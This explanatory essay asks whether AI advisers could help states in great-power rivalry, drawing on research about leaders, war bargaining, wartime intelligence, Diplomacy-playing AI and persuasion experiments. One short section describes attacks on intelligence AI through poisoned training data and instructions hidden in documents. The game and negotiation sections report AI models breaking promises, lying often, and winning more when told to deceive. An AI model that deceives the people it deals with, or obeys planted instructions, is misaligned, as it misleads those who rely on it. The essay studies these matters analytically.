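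Nolan thinks resources and endurance decide most major wars, but his argument partly supports the case for advice. The winners he admires survived early defeats, and their leaders had to decide to stay on the defensive and build coalitions. He is sceptical of genius on the battlefield, which a strategic adviser doesn't need. Bismarck's three wars are an awkward exception to his pattern because they were short and successful. They stayed short partly because no coalition formed against Prussia.

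Even a complete list of great-power contests would be short. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. If the side with better strategists had won 10 of the 16, the result could still be due to chance, since a fair coin lands heads at least 10 times in 16 flips about 23 percent of the time. The cases also overlap, since several involve the same countries, and military technology changed from galleys to missiles over the period they cover.

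To build a fair sample, researchers would first define what counts as a contest, then include every case that fits, even rivalries that faded without a war. They would measure each side's resources at the start and rate its strategy from what leaders knew and wrote at the time. They would hide the outcome from the raters as far as possible, though this is hardly possible for famous wars. Disputes that a good minister settled early would be the hardest cases to include because they may have left little trace.

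### Measuring what leaders change

Economists have avoided some of these problems by studying rulers instead of contests. In *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2005) found 57 usable cases of leaders who died in office of natural causes or accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of such deaths doesn't usually depend on the economy, so if growth changes unusually often after them, the change of leader is the likely reason.

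Their test compares the change in average growth after each leader's death with that country's normal variation in growth. Suppose a country's annual growth has a standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) of 5 percentage points, and the researchers compare the five years before a death with the five years after. Chance alone would typically make the two averages differ by about 3.2 points. If differences in leader quality also typically shift growth by 1.5 points, the typical difference rises to 3.8. That increase is too small to detect in a single country but can be detected across dozens.

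Jones and Olken estimate an effect of about that size, in which a leader one standard deviation better raises growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. Over 25 years, that would make an economy 45 percent larger than it would otherwise be. So good leadership can produce the resources that the case for output relies on. They found the effect in autocracies, especially where no party or legislature limited the ruler, but not in democracies. They saw no unusual change in wars after leaders died, but wars are rare, and 57 deaths may be too few to detect a change.

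Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, used a different test. They measured how closely changes in growth matched leaders' periods in power, then shuffled the order of leaders within each country 1,000 times and measured again. The real order fitted better than all but 3 of the shuffled ones. Their estimate of the effect is also about 1.5 percentage points a year, and they attribute roughly 24 percent of the variation in growth within countries to leaders. The same method showed clear effects for sports coaches but little effect for chief executives. Smith and Gray (2021), in *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context*, have since adapted it to pre-modern history.

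Although leaders matter in general, we may not be able to tell which ones were good. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, tried to estimate each leader's contribution to economic growth since 1950. Of the 650 leaders who served at least three years and had complete data, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero. Assuming all leaders were equally good gave smaller errors than judging each one by the country's average growth during their tenure. If years of growth figures can't show whether most leaders were skilled, one event, the unification of Germany, is weak evidence of Bismarck's skill. However, historians also have his letters and the record of what his rivals wanted, which are kinds of evidence that growth figures leave out.

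*History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) is the study closest to great-power competition. It covers 339 European monarchs from 13 states between about 1000 and 1800, who inherited their thrones regardless of ability. The study uses inbreeding to separate rulers' ability from their circumstances. Generations of marriage between relatives lowered some rulers' mental ability, and royal families did not know that it would. Carlos II of Spain was the son of an uncle and niece, but he was as inbred as a child of two siblings because his parents' ancestors had also married relatives.

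Ottinger and Voigtländer estimate that a ruler who was one standard deviation more capable left the state with 16 percent more territory and 14 percent more people in its cities. More capable rulers also entered fewer foreign wars and won more of their battles. People who believe in the value of strategic advice would predict this pattern, and the method doesn't depend on picking famous cases. But in states where parliaments or other bodies seriously limited the monarch's power, the monarch's ability made almost no difference.

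The evidence on generals is thinner. A study of several hundred American Civil War commanders, summarised by PoliSciData, found that success in battle was correlated with competence for the Union and with loyalty for the Confederacy. These correlations don't establish cause, because a government may give its best generals easier or harder battles.

All these studies compare one human leader with another, and none measures the effect of advice. An ordinary ruler with a superb AI adviser might do as well as an able ruler, or might ignore its advice. The adviser might also be better than any ruler in the data, in which case past differences between leaders would understate what it could add. The findings on parliaments suggest that advice to one person would change more in an autocracy than in a country where a parliament limits the ruler. But an adviser that could also persuade the legislature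 might weaken the limits that made able kings ineffective.

### What would settle the three cases

The most useful evidence about the conquests would be a list of every Spanish and Portuguese expedition of the period, including failures, with each one's size, weapons and horses, the diseases it spread and the divisions among its opponents. Kokotajlo's explanation would be much stronger if experienced captains did better than inexperienced ones under similar conditions, and much weaker if success depended almost entirely on finding a divided empire during an epidemic. More native-language records from Tlaxcala could help show whether its leaders would have used any armed newcomer against the Aztecs.

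The lesson of the German case depends on why Russia and Britain changed sides. If Russian ministers in 1890 and British ministers after 1900 mainly feared Germany's size, a second Bismarck could have delayed the coalition but probably not prevented it. If they responded mainly to the lapsed treaty, the bond ban and the fleet, better choices could have kept at least one of the two countries neutral. Russia wanted to renew the treaty in 1890, which favours the second explanation for the first few years. Comparing Prussia's retreat before Austria at Olmütz in 1850 with its victory in 1866 would also help show how much Bismarck mattered, but historians would first have to work out how much of the difference came from railways, rifles and army reform.

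The Cold War case depends on what Stalin would have done if the United States had defended more or fewer places than Kennan advised. Soviet records of decisions over Iran, Turkey and Berlin can help answer this, because in each place Moscow pressed and then stopped. Evidence that it stopped in response to particular American moves would support strategy as the explanation. If Soviet leaders thought they were too weak for a war whatever Washington did, American resources were the main reason it stopped. Archives cannot show what would have happened if Truman had taken von Neumann's advice.

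## What better information about a rival is worth

American leaders in the late 1940s had to guess how far Stalin would go, and historians with access to Soviet archives still disagree. An adviser that could have told Truman would have been valuable even if it had no talent for strategy. The value of such information depends on how much ignorance of a rival harms a state, and the best-known account of that harm comes from a theory of why wars happen.

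### Why rational states fight

The political scientist James Fearon (1995) argues in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that because war destroys lives and property, both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever settlement the war eventually produced. A good explanation of a war therefore has to cover why the two sides couldn't find a deal, as well as why war looked attractive to one of them.

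Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a province. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 0.1. Fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B, so any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than war. If *p* is A's chance of winning and *c* is each side's cost, this bargaining range runs from *p* − *c* to *p* + *c*.

The result assumes that leaders dislike large gambles and can divide the prize. Fearon thinks they can usually divide it, because states can add money or concessions on other matters to a deal. For example, the United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia.

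If B wrongly believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.3, it will offer at most 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. A will refuse anything below 0.5, so they fight. When each side loses 0.1 by fighting, B has to underestimate A's chance by more than 0.2 before no deal is possible. A more destructive war leaves room for larger mistakes. If each side lost 0.4 by fighting, A would accept anything above 0.2, and B would offer up to 0.7 even with the same mistaken belief.

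Two perfectly rational governments with the same facts should reach the same estimate. When two governments disagree, either one of them has reasoned badly about a complicated question or one has private information about its own strength or resolve. An AI adviser could correct the bad reasoning, but it can't deduce a figure that a rival keeps secret.

Fearon's main contribution is to explain why governments often can't simply tell each other the truth. A state that would give way has good reason to say it will fight, so a rival learns little from hearing it. On 21 July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the German foreign secretary had already told Germany's ambassador in London to expect some bluster from St Petersburg. States can make threats more believable by doing something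 a bluffing state would be less willing to do, such as mobilising troops, but that can itself start the war.

Sometimes a state has to hide its strength. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders felt almost certain that they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and knew how much its own army had improved. It would have accepted a compromise, but it had no way to show the Russians why they should offer one. They would not have believed a boast, and a convincing explanation would have given away the plan of attack. Better information helped Japan, the poorer country, win, but the gap in information also helped cause a war that neither government particularly wanted.

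### Who gains from knowing more

Knowledge that both sides share makes peace more likely. In the example, they can settle if both learn that A's chance of winning is 0.6. If only one side has the knowledge, it can use it to get better terms. For instance, if only A learns the most B would concede, A can demand nearly 0.7, when it might otherwise have settled for 0.5, the least it would accept.

One-sided knowledge can also prevent a war by showing a state how much its rival would concede. Suppose A doesn't know how much harm B expects from a war. If the harm equals 0.3 of the prize's value, B would concede up to 0.9 of the prize to avoid fighting. If it equals 0.1, B would concede up to 0.7. A can make only one demand. B would accept a demand for 0.7 in either case. B would accept a demand for 0.9 only if it expects the greater harm. Otherwise the demand would lead to a war, which is worth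 0.5 to A.

| Chance that B is fearful | A's best demand without an adviser | A's average | Risk of war | A's average if an adviser reveals B's limit | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.9 | 0.74 | 40% | 0.82 | none |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.70 | none | 0.76 | none |

In the upper row, the adviser removes a 40 percent risk of war. A keeps the whole benefit, because B gets what it would have got anyway, either a tenth of the prize or the value of fighting. In the lower row, A was going to be cautious, so the adviser prevents no war and only helps A take more from a fearful B. In both rows A gains about a tenth, roughly the lead a state builds by growing one percentage point faster than its rival for ten years. But this gain comes from a single dispute and depends on A being the side that makes the demand.

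The 40 percent risk also shows why individual wars are hard to predict. Even though A reasons correctly from what it knows, whether war follows depends on something it can't see. *War Is in the Error Term*, a response to Fearon, therefore argues that explaining a particular war is much like explaining why a coin came up heads.

A rival whose secret weakness is exposed may try to correct it. The Cold War offers a peacetime example. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet long-range missiles, and many Americans believed that their country had fallen behind. Satellite photographs later showed that the Soviet Union had very few. In October 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, a senior Pentagon official said publicly that the United States was well ahead. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about his missiles, and a year later he put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for the weakness.

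### Reading the enemy's messages

The best test of one-sided knowledge is Ultra, the British codename for intelligence from the enemy's most important cyphers in the Second World War. Harry Hinsley, a Cambridge historian who had worked at Bletchley Park, the British code-breaking centre, traced its effects campaign by campaign in *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992).

Ultra's effect was clearest in the Atlantic. In June 1941 Bletchley began reading the German navy's Enigma messages almost as soon as it intercepted them, and the British steered their convoys around the submarines. German submarines had sunk 282,000 tons of shipping a month over the previous four months. From July to December they averaged 120,000 tons a month, although Germany had more of them at sea. Hinsley estimates that this saved about 1.5 million tons of shipping, or 350 ships, which is half of what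 Holtzendorff's submarines sank in their first five months in 1917.

Knowing the enemy's plans was less useful when the British lacked the forces to act on them. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete had full details of the German attack but still lost the island, though they inflicted heavy losses. By March 1943 there were so many submarines in the Atlantic that convoys could no longer avoid them. The Allies then defeated the submarines with better radar, more aircraft and stronger escorts, and Ultra made all of these more effective. Hinsley thinks Ultra mattered less at Alamein in October 1942 than Britain's advantage of about five to one in tanks and aircraft.

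The intelligence advantage also shifted between the two sides. In the first half of 1942 the Germans read the cypher of the American military attaché in Cairo, which helped Rommel drive the British back across the desert. Bletchley regained access to German army messages that summer, and Hinsley agrees with the British commander that Rommel would otherwise have reached Cairo.

People still argue over how much all this changed the length of the war. Bletchley's work stayed secret until the 1970s, and the first revelations led to very large claims. Deutsch, in *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, describes writers who thought it might even have affected who won. Hinsley thinks the Allies would have won anyway, but later. Britain survived until June 1941 with little help from Ultra, the Soviet Union survived the first German offensives without any that he knew of, and the United States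 joined the war that December. But he thinks that without Ultra, Rommel would have taken Egypt, submarines would have delayed the build-up in Britain, and the Allies might have had to put off the Normandy landings until 1946. The British Academy's *Hinsley, Francis Harry, 1918-1998* records his estimate that the war would have lasted at least one year longer, and perhaps two.

A later landing in France would not necessarily have meant a later end to the war. Hinsley admits he can't say whether the Soviet army would have beaten Germany in the meantime, or what the Allies would have done with the atomic bomb, which was ready in the summer of 1945. The intelligence could plausibly have shortened the war by a year or two only if neither would have ended it sooner. Even on his estimate, one of the greatest intelligence successes in history sped up the richer side's victory but didn't decide who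 won. It did save an enormous number of lives and ships, and a side with fewer resources might have needed it to survive.

### Why warnings fail

In the last months of the war, the Allies had more decrypts than ever and still suffered a defeat at Arnhem and a surprise German offensive in the Ardennes. Hinsley thinks they might have avoided both if they had considered Ultra more carefully.

In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), Richard Betts argued that governments can't eliminate such failures by reorganising their intelligence services, because the evidence before an attack is ambiguous and reforms become less effective over time. The major failures he studied happened less because analysts missed the relevant facts than because leaders misread or dismissed them. The usual remedies also have drawbacks. A government that always plans for the worst case, for example, will spend a great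 deal preparing for attacks that never come.

False alarms make real warnings harder to believe. Betts notes that Israel's military command thought an attack more likely in May 1973 than in October. None came in May, and the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility. In October he was worried but could not persuade his colleagues, and Egypt and Syria attacked. A correct warning can also look like a false alarm, because an attacker who has lost the advantage of surprise may call off the attack.

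Suppose a government goes through 1,000 tense weeks and is attacked in 10 of them. An adviser that catches 9 of the attacks but raises a false alarm in 5 percent of the other weeks will give about 50 false warnings, and leaders will soon learn to ignore it. Cutting the false alarm rate to 1 percent would leave about 10 false warnings and improve the adviser's credibility much more than catching the tenth attack would. Betts repeats a story about a British official who denied every year from 1903 to 1950 that war was coming, and said he had been wrong only twice. Similarly, an adviser that never warned of anything would be right 99 percent of the time but miss all 10 attacks.

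Calling intelligence failures "inevitable" means only that some will always happen. Betts also discussed intelligence successes in a podcast for the US Army War College's War Room. According to the podcast's summary, successes far outnumber failures but get less attention. Better analysis would be very valuable if it could prevent three in ten surprise attacks.

Sometimes, though, the facts are missing. In October 2002 American intelligence agencies wrongly concluded that Iraq had active programmes to build weapons of mass destruction. According to The American Interest (2007), Betts thinks the agencies drew the right conclusion from the evidence they had, and blames the collection of evidence more than the analysis. An AI adviser working from the same reports would probably have made the same mistake.

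### What AI adds

Intelligence services collect information and work out what it means. Martin, a counterintelligence analyst, calls these tasks sensing and sense-making in *AI and expertise*, a 2026 article in the CIA's journal. So far AI seems to help more with sense-making, because agencies already gather far more than their staff can read. Betts wrote that even in a junior job on the staff of the US National Security Council, he never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

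American agencies already use AI for this. William Burns, who ran the CIA until January 2025, said that AI models helped analysts digest open sources and process material from spies, according to The Star's *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race* reports that the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said in September 2026 that it was giving officers advanced models. The agency also plans to give analysts "AI coworkers" that would sort incoming material, point out trends and help draft judgements. Ellis said these would not do the thinking, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

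Faster reading would have helped with only some of Bletchley's problems. During the battle of Gazala in 1942, British commanders at first got German army messages at least a week late because Bletchley needed that long to decrypt them. An AI system that summarised each message in a second would hardly have shortened the delay. It might have helped more before Arnhem and the Ardennes, when the Allies had the messages but misjudged what they meant.

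AI could also preserve doubts that get lost on the way to a president. An intelligence report usually leaves out the alternative explanations its writer considered and the reasons for distrusting a source. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* argues that AI lets analysts assess explanations and sources at scale and record how they did it, so that others can search and check that work later. A minister could then ask what would have to be true for the main conclusion to be wrong. In *Emergent Intelligence*, Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen go further and imagine collection, analysis and reporting happening at once and adjusting to each other, which they say would need substantial advances in AI.

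The CIA spent about two years developing the chatbot in The Star's headline, which lets analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. It could be good at predicting a leader's habits, such as how he reacts to a public insult. If Fearon is right, it would probably be worse at predicting how much he would concede in a dispute before fighting, because his speeches and letters are full of bluffs. A model trained on Russian statements from before 1914 would have learned to talk like a Russian minister, but the Germans already knew how Russian ministers talked. To be useful, it would have had to learn which kinds of threats Russia carried out, and there were few examples.

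If AI made secrets harder for both sides to keep, war could become less likely. A Russian warning in 1914 would have been more convincing if the Germans had been reading the tsar's private orders and the tsar had known it. But a government that knows its rival is reading its orders can also write false ones to mislead it.

### Deceiving a rival's AI

That kind of deception may become much easier. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Thomas Mulligan (2026) imagines a country that uses AI to fake ten phone calls for every important one it makes. Only one in eleven of the calls its rivals intercept would be real. If the rivals had software that caught 90 percent of the fakes and never rejected a real call, half of the remaining calls would still be fake. The software would have to catch 99 percent of the fakes for about nine in ten of the remaining calls to be real. The country could respond by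 making more fakes.

Mulligan, a researcher at RAND and a former CIA officer, thinks this will make human spies more valuable. An agent in the right office might know only that a call took place, and software could supply what was said. But agents can also use AI to invent convincing reports and documents, and AI surveillance will make it harder to meet them safely.

A rival can also attack the AI system itself. The report that RIA Novosti carried lists several methods, including corrupting a model's training data and hiding instructions in a document that the model will later read. A model may follow instructions in a captured memo that might make a human analyst suspicious. Deception would matter most if many analysts relied on the same model, since one successful trick could mislead all of them.

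To deceive an adviser well, a rival needs to know what the adviser looks for. In 1944 the Allies invented an army in south-east England to persuade the Germans that the invasion would come at Calais, and decrypted messages helped them check that the Germans believed it. Hackers may have gained similar insight by entering an unclassified system that CIA analysts use to study public sources, a breach reported in November 2026. International Business Times UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026) quotes security experts who think the analysts' searches could reveal what American intelligence is watching and where its blind spots are. The attackers' identity remains unclear.

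### Secrets that leave no data

Some facts never reach any system that an AI adviser could read. Until the end of 1943, Ultra provided no information on German strength in France, because German forces still used telephone and telegraph lines that the British couldn't tap. The Allies relied on resistance networks, agents and aerial photographs. When German units began using radio more, Bletchley supplied most of the missing information, and by the invasion the Allied list of 58 German divisions had only two important errors. One was the exact position of a tank division near Caen, which Hinsley thinks was decisive in the Allies' failure to take the city in the first two days.

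Intercepting a rival's plans is probably harder in peacetime than it was in war. Armies on the move have to transmit, whereas a few leaders planning something for next year can talk in person. Mulligan lists foreign leaders' intentions and computers with no outside connection among the things that only human sources may be able to reach. According to the RIA Novosti report, peacetime data cannot substitute for data from a real crisis. A leader may also not have decided yet. If Stalin didn't know in 1946 what he would do about Berlin in 1948, no spy could have reported it.

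Mulligan also expects AI to make good technical intelligence cheap enough for many states to have. He compares this to horse betting, where gamblers with statistical models made fortunes in the 1980s. Serious bettors all use such models now, and the remaining profit comes from what the models miss. If he is right, AI that reads intercepts will give a great power an advantage for a while, and then the power will need it just to keep up with its rivals.

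### When both sides already know

Even perfect knowledge on both sides would not prevent every war. Fearon's other main explanation for war is the commitment problem, in which both sides can see a deal they would prefer to fighting but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems too, and that commitment problems may explain some of what information-based theories leave out.

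Suppose A and B share a prize that yields 1 a year for ten years. A would win a war today with probability 0.3, but it is growing fast, and from next year its chance will be 0.8. A war reduces each side's payoff by 1, and the winner gets the prize for the remaining years. If B fights now, its expected payoff is 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6. If B waits, A can give it at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. Next year a war would be worth only 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 0.8 to B, so A will offer no more than that in total for the other nine years. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.8 to B, so B attacks.

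Both would do better if B got seven-tenths of the prize every year, which would give B 7 and A 3. A can expect only 2 from a war today, so it would promise this. But nothing would stop A from breaking the promise once it was stronger, and B knows it. Neither side has misjudged anything, and a better forecast of A's growth could even cause the war, because B would have stayed at peace if it hadn't noticed the growth.

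A state whose rival is pulling ahead in AI could be in B's position. Fearon points out that B need only fear the terms it will have to accept later, not an invasion.

Advice could still help, but only advice about what to give up. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by handing over or limiting some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they compensated each other for conquests. In the example, even if A gave B the whole prize in the first year, A would also have to hold its future chance of victory to about one in three, forgoing nearly all of its growth in power. A would then get 4 over the ten years, twice what it could expect from the war.

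## Whether better advice can win and hold allies

A rising state that limits its own strength may avoid war with its rival and keep other countries from joining that rival. Over a long contest, keeping those countries friendly or neutral could be worth more than decades of growth.

### What one ally is worth

Suppose four powers, A, B, C and D, have strengths of 40, 35, 15 and 10. A and B are rivals, and each side is as strong as its members combined.

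| C's choice | D's choice | A's side | B's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joins B | Joins B | 40 | 60 |
| Stays neutral | Joins B | 40 | 45 |
| Joins B | Joins A | 50 | 50 |
| Joins A | Joins B | 55 | 45 |
| Joins A | Joins A | 65 | 35 |

B is weaker than A but wins 60 to 40 if both small powers join it. If C joins A instead, B loses 45 to 55. To match A's side without C, B would have to grow by 29 percent, from 35 to 45, while the others did not grow. Gaining that much on the others would take about 26 years if B grew one percentage point a year faster than they did, or a little over three years if B grew at 10 percent a year and the others at 2 percent.

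C's choice matters this much because a country that changes sides weakens one coalition and strengthens the other. But C's neutrality is enough for B, since B and D together still have 45 against A's 40, and neutrality is usually easier to obtain than an alliance. An adviser could therefore help B a great deal just by telling it to stop frightening C.

Adding up allies' strengths overstates a coalition's power, because allies disagree about aims and wait for each other to fight. Even so, B needs only 5 units from C and D, a fifth of their combined strength, to match A.

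### Why a well-advised state may lose friends

The political scientist Stephen Walt argued in *The origins of alliances* that countries join forces against whichever state threatens them most, whereas an older theory predicts that they unite against the strongest. He studied alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, and found that states were more likely to unite against a threatening power than to side with it, and that ideology and foreign aid mattered less than threats.

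In Walt's theory, the threat a state poses depends on its total power, how close it is, how well it can attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. This helps explain why most rich countries sided with the United States after 1945, even though it was stronger than the Soviet Union. The Soviet army was in the middle of Europe, while the American homeland was an ocean away. Walt (2026) wrote in *The Balance-of-Power Theory Strikes Again* that nobody should be surprised at how the world was reacting to President Trump's threats.

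A superb adviser could make a state seem more threatening. The state would get more from its resources, and its war plans would probably improve. If it began to win every dispute, its neighbours might conclude that it wanted more. Foreign governments might also overestimate the advice, because they can't measure its quality the way they can count tanks in satellite photographs.

Suppose C measures the threat from each rival by multiplying the rival's effective strength by the chance that it would use that strength against C, which C puts at 20 percent for both A and B. The threat is 40 × 0.2 = 8 from A and 35 × 0.2 = 7 from B, so C joins B and D, and their side leads A by 60 to 40. B then gets an adviser that makes it a quarter more effective. Its effective strength rises to 43.75 and the threat from it to 8.75, so C joins A instead. B and D now trail A and C by 53.75 to 55.

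The same adviser could also prevent this. If B's behavior lowered C's estimate from 20 percent to 18 percent, the threat from B would be just under 7.9. C would stay, and B's side would have 68.75 against A's 40.

An AI adviser could easily foresee the general danger, since any large language model's training data includes writing about balancing. Predicting when a particular country would change sides would be harder, because that depends on what a few people there privately believe. The remedy is also unattractive, because B would have to pass up gains, as Bismarck did when he stopped the Prussian army from marching on Vienna. A government that judged its adviser by how many disputes the government won would be encouraging it to recommend taking those gains.

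Balancing also fails if one state is stronger than all the others combined. If B had 60 percent of all strength, the other three together couldn't match it, and C might decide to join the winner. A self-reinforcing lead in AI could therefore free a state from worrying about coalitions, while a state with a moderate lead would still have to guard against them.

### AI systems in the game of Diplomacy

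*Diplomacy* is a board game in which seven players each control a European power before the First World War. The board has 34 supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet, and a player who captures 18 wins. Players negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. The starting positions are roughly balanced, so players need allies to get ahead.

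In 2022, Meta introduced Cicero, which played the board game Diplomacy by combining a small language model with a separate system for planning moves. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of players who had played more than one game. Many people concluded that AI had mastered negotiation.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested that conclusion in 24 games. Two to four people played in each, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. Cicero won 20 games. Its copies held 99 of the 168 seats, so they would have won about 14 games if they had been no better than the people.

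To measure persuasion, the researchers recorded the moves each player planned before talking to anyone, then checked whether the player switched to a move someone else had suggested. People's suggestions to other people succeeded 21.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for Cicero's suggestions to people. In another 180 games, Cicero played only against copies of itself, some of which could send messages. The best form of communication added about 0.2 supply centres, which could be chance, while playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. So Cicero won mainly by planning good moves.

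Newer systems need no special training to play Diplomacy. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2026) described the board in text so that ordinary language models could play full games. Each model played France 20 times against six copies of a small model called Devstral-Small. Larger models generally did better, although between 6 and 14 percent of the models' orders were invalid.

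Four models that played eight games each were unreliable allies, breaking between 35 and 51 percent of their promises, according to an AI judge. They usually kept promises to stay out of a fight but broke most promises to support another player's units or join an attack.

For nearly all the models, relations with other players got much worse as they gained supply centres. This resembles Walt's balancing, but the rules encourage it because only one player can win, which gives everyone else a reason to stop the leader. OpenAI's o3 kept good relations even with a large army, but this may have hurt its score. It clearly outscored a Chinese model, Kimi K2, when players couldn't send messages, but the difference nearly disappeared when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's friendships made it reluctant to take territory from its allies.

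Games of Diplomacy between people give some idea of what good negotiators do. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label the messages in about 4,000 of these games. Players who discussed specific moves, built rapport and explained their reasoning tended to gain more supply centres in that year of the game. The correlations were modest, between 0.18 and 0.24, and players who were already doing well may have had more to talk about. Three small language models writing replies in the same situations offered less reassurance than people did.

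A newer game shows more directly how much alliances help. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had four players fight over a map of 12 territories, each with a secret goal and a limited view of the board. Over 162 starting positions, a mixed group of AI models won 22.2 percent of games when they could negotiate. A model won only 12.3 percent when its opponents could negotiate and it could not. The researchers designed the game to reward cooperation, so this drop of almost half is probably larger than it would be in a war game that rewards cooperation less.

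Forty students and staff at Berkeley also played 82 games, each against three AI models, and won 41.5 percent. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 percent from the same positions, so a leading model from early 2026 was about as good as these non-experts. The people bargained harder and rarely promised to send troops to help an opponent. The AI models' win rate rose to 30.9 percent when the researchers told them to bargain more aggressively, and to 32.7 percent when told to deceive.

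### Persuading strangers and striking deals

Governments also try to win over foreign officials, parliaments and voters. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and rated it again.

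| Human persuaders | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|
| Members of the public | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching against the AI | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 5.9 |

The AI won mostly because it could supply more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. People were also about as likely to believe false claims as true ones. A foreign minister has staff to check claims and could also use an AI system to check them, so the advantage of supplying more information would probably shrink in talks between governments.

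The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to almost nothing. One conversation can't sustain an alliance for decades, although a government could repeat the conversations.

Changing people's opinions may not change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 people in total, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The AI raised the share of people who signed by as much as 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most did not get the most signatures. AI changed the opinions of people who didn't support a petition, but mostly got signatures from people who already did. If the same is true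 of countries, AI may be better at getting a friendly country to act than at winning over a hostile one.

Allies also have to agree on who pays for what. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had business students negotiate with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. GPT-5 did at least as well as the students in 89 negotiations over the price of a property and 55 over a job offer with several terms, although the students had just been trained in deals like the job offer.

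For allies, the size of the joint gain may matter more than who gets the larger share. Two copies of GPT-5 negotiating a job offer with each other achieved 96 percent of the greatest possible joint gain, compared with 87 percent for pairs of students. An ally has a reason to stay if an adviser finds a better deal for both sides, but it may look for another partner if it keeps getting the smaller share. Some models also lied often. An AI judge put the rate at about 40 percent for Gemini 3 Pro and much lower for models from xAI.

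In most of these experiments, the AI spoke or acted for itself, whereas a strategic adviser leaves the decision to people. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared the two arrangements in a three-player trading game with 243 people. In one version, an AI adviser proposed trades that the player could change or refuse, and in another, the player could let the AI trade alone. More players preferred the adviser (44 percent) than delegation (19 percent), but only delegation clearly raised the group's total gains. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in both versions, but players with an adviser often changed or ignored them. Letting the AI trade also helped the other players, which suggests that an ally could benefit from its partner's AI.

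### What games and surveys leave out

Real alliances rarely have a single winner. NATO's members have protected each other since 1949, and none of them has to betray the rest to succeed. In a board game with a single winner, players know that cooperation has to end, so they have good reason to betray their allies first.

Suppose an alliance is worth 1 point a year to a state, and the state can gain 5 points at once by betraying its ally. Betrayal is better if the game ends in three years, but worse if the rivalry lasts another 20, because the state gives up 20 points and may lose other allies as well. An AI adviser that learned statecraft from short games might therefore overestimate how useful deception is in a long rivalry. The models that won more often after O'Neill and colleagues told them to deceive never had to play the same opponents again with a reputation for deceit.

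Board games also have no parliaments or elections. A player in *Diplomacy* who promises to move a fleet can always order the move, but a prime minister who promises one may need a majority, and may lose the next election to someone who opposes the alliance. Woodrow Wilson persuaded other leaders to create the League of Nations after the First World War, but the US Senate refused to let the United States join. A good adviser would need to understand politics in an ally's capital as well as at home, which none of these games tests.

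The persuasion experiments leave out existing relationships. Participants were strangers taking paid surveys, with little at stake. Diplomats may deal with the same counterparts for years and remember who misled them. A Polish government deciding whether to trust Russia also has centuries of history to consider, and a well-written message would do little to change its mind.

### When the other side expects a trick

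Allies may discount a promise if they think a superior strategist wrote it. Suppose B offers C a deal in which C gains 4 if B keeps its word and loses 6 if B doesn't. C should accept only if B is more than 60 percent likely to be honest. C believes that half of all such offers are dishonest, but its diplomats can spot two-thirds of the dishonest ones before signing. Three-quarters of the offers that pass this check are honest, so C accepts them.

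B then gets an adviser so good that C can't tell B's dishonest offers from its honest ones. To C, any offer now has only a 50 percent chance of being honest, so C refuses them all, and B loses C as an ally even if B never meant to cheat.

Cicero had a mild version of this problem. Its human opponents, who knew that some players were AI, suspected that 14.4 percent of its messages were lies, compared with 7.1 percent of messages from other people. Yet Cicero seemed to break its promises to people about half as often as people broke theirs to each other, according to Wongkamjan and colleagues. The comparison is rough because about half of the broken promises their method flagged were false positives. People also admitted to lying in about 5 percent of their messages to Cicero and 2 percent of their messages to each other.

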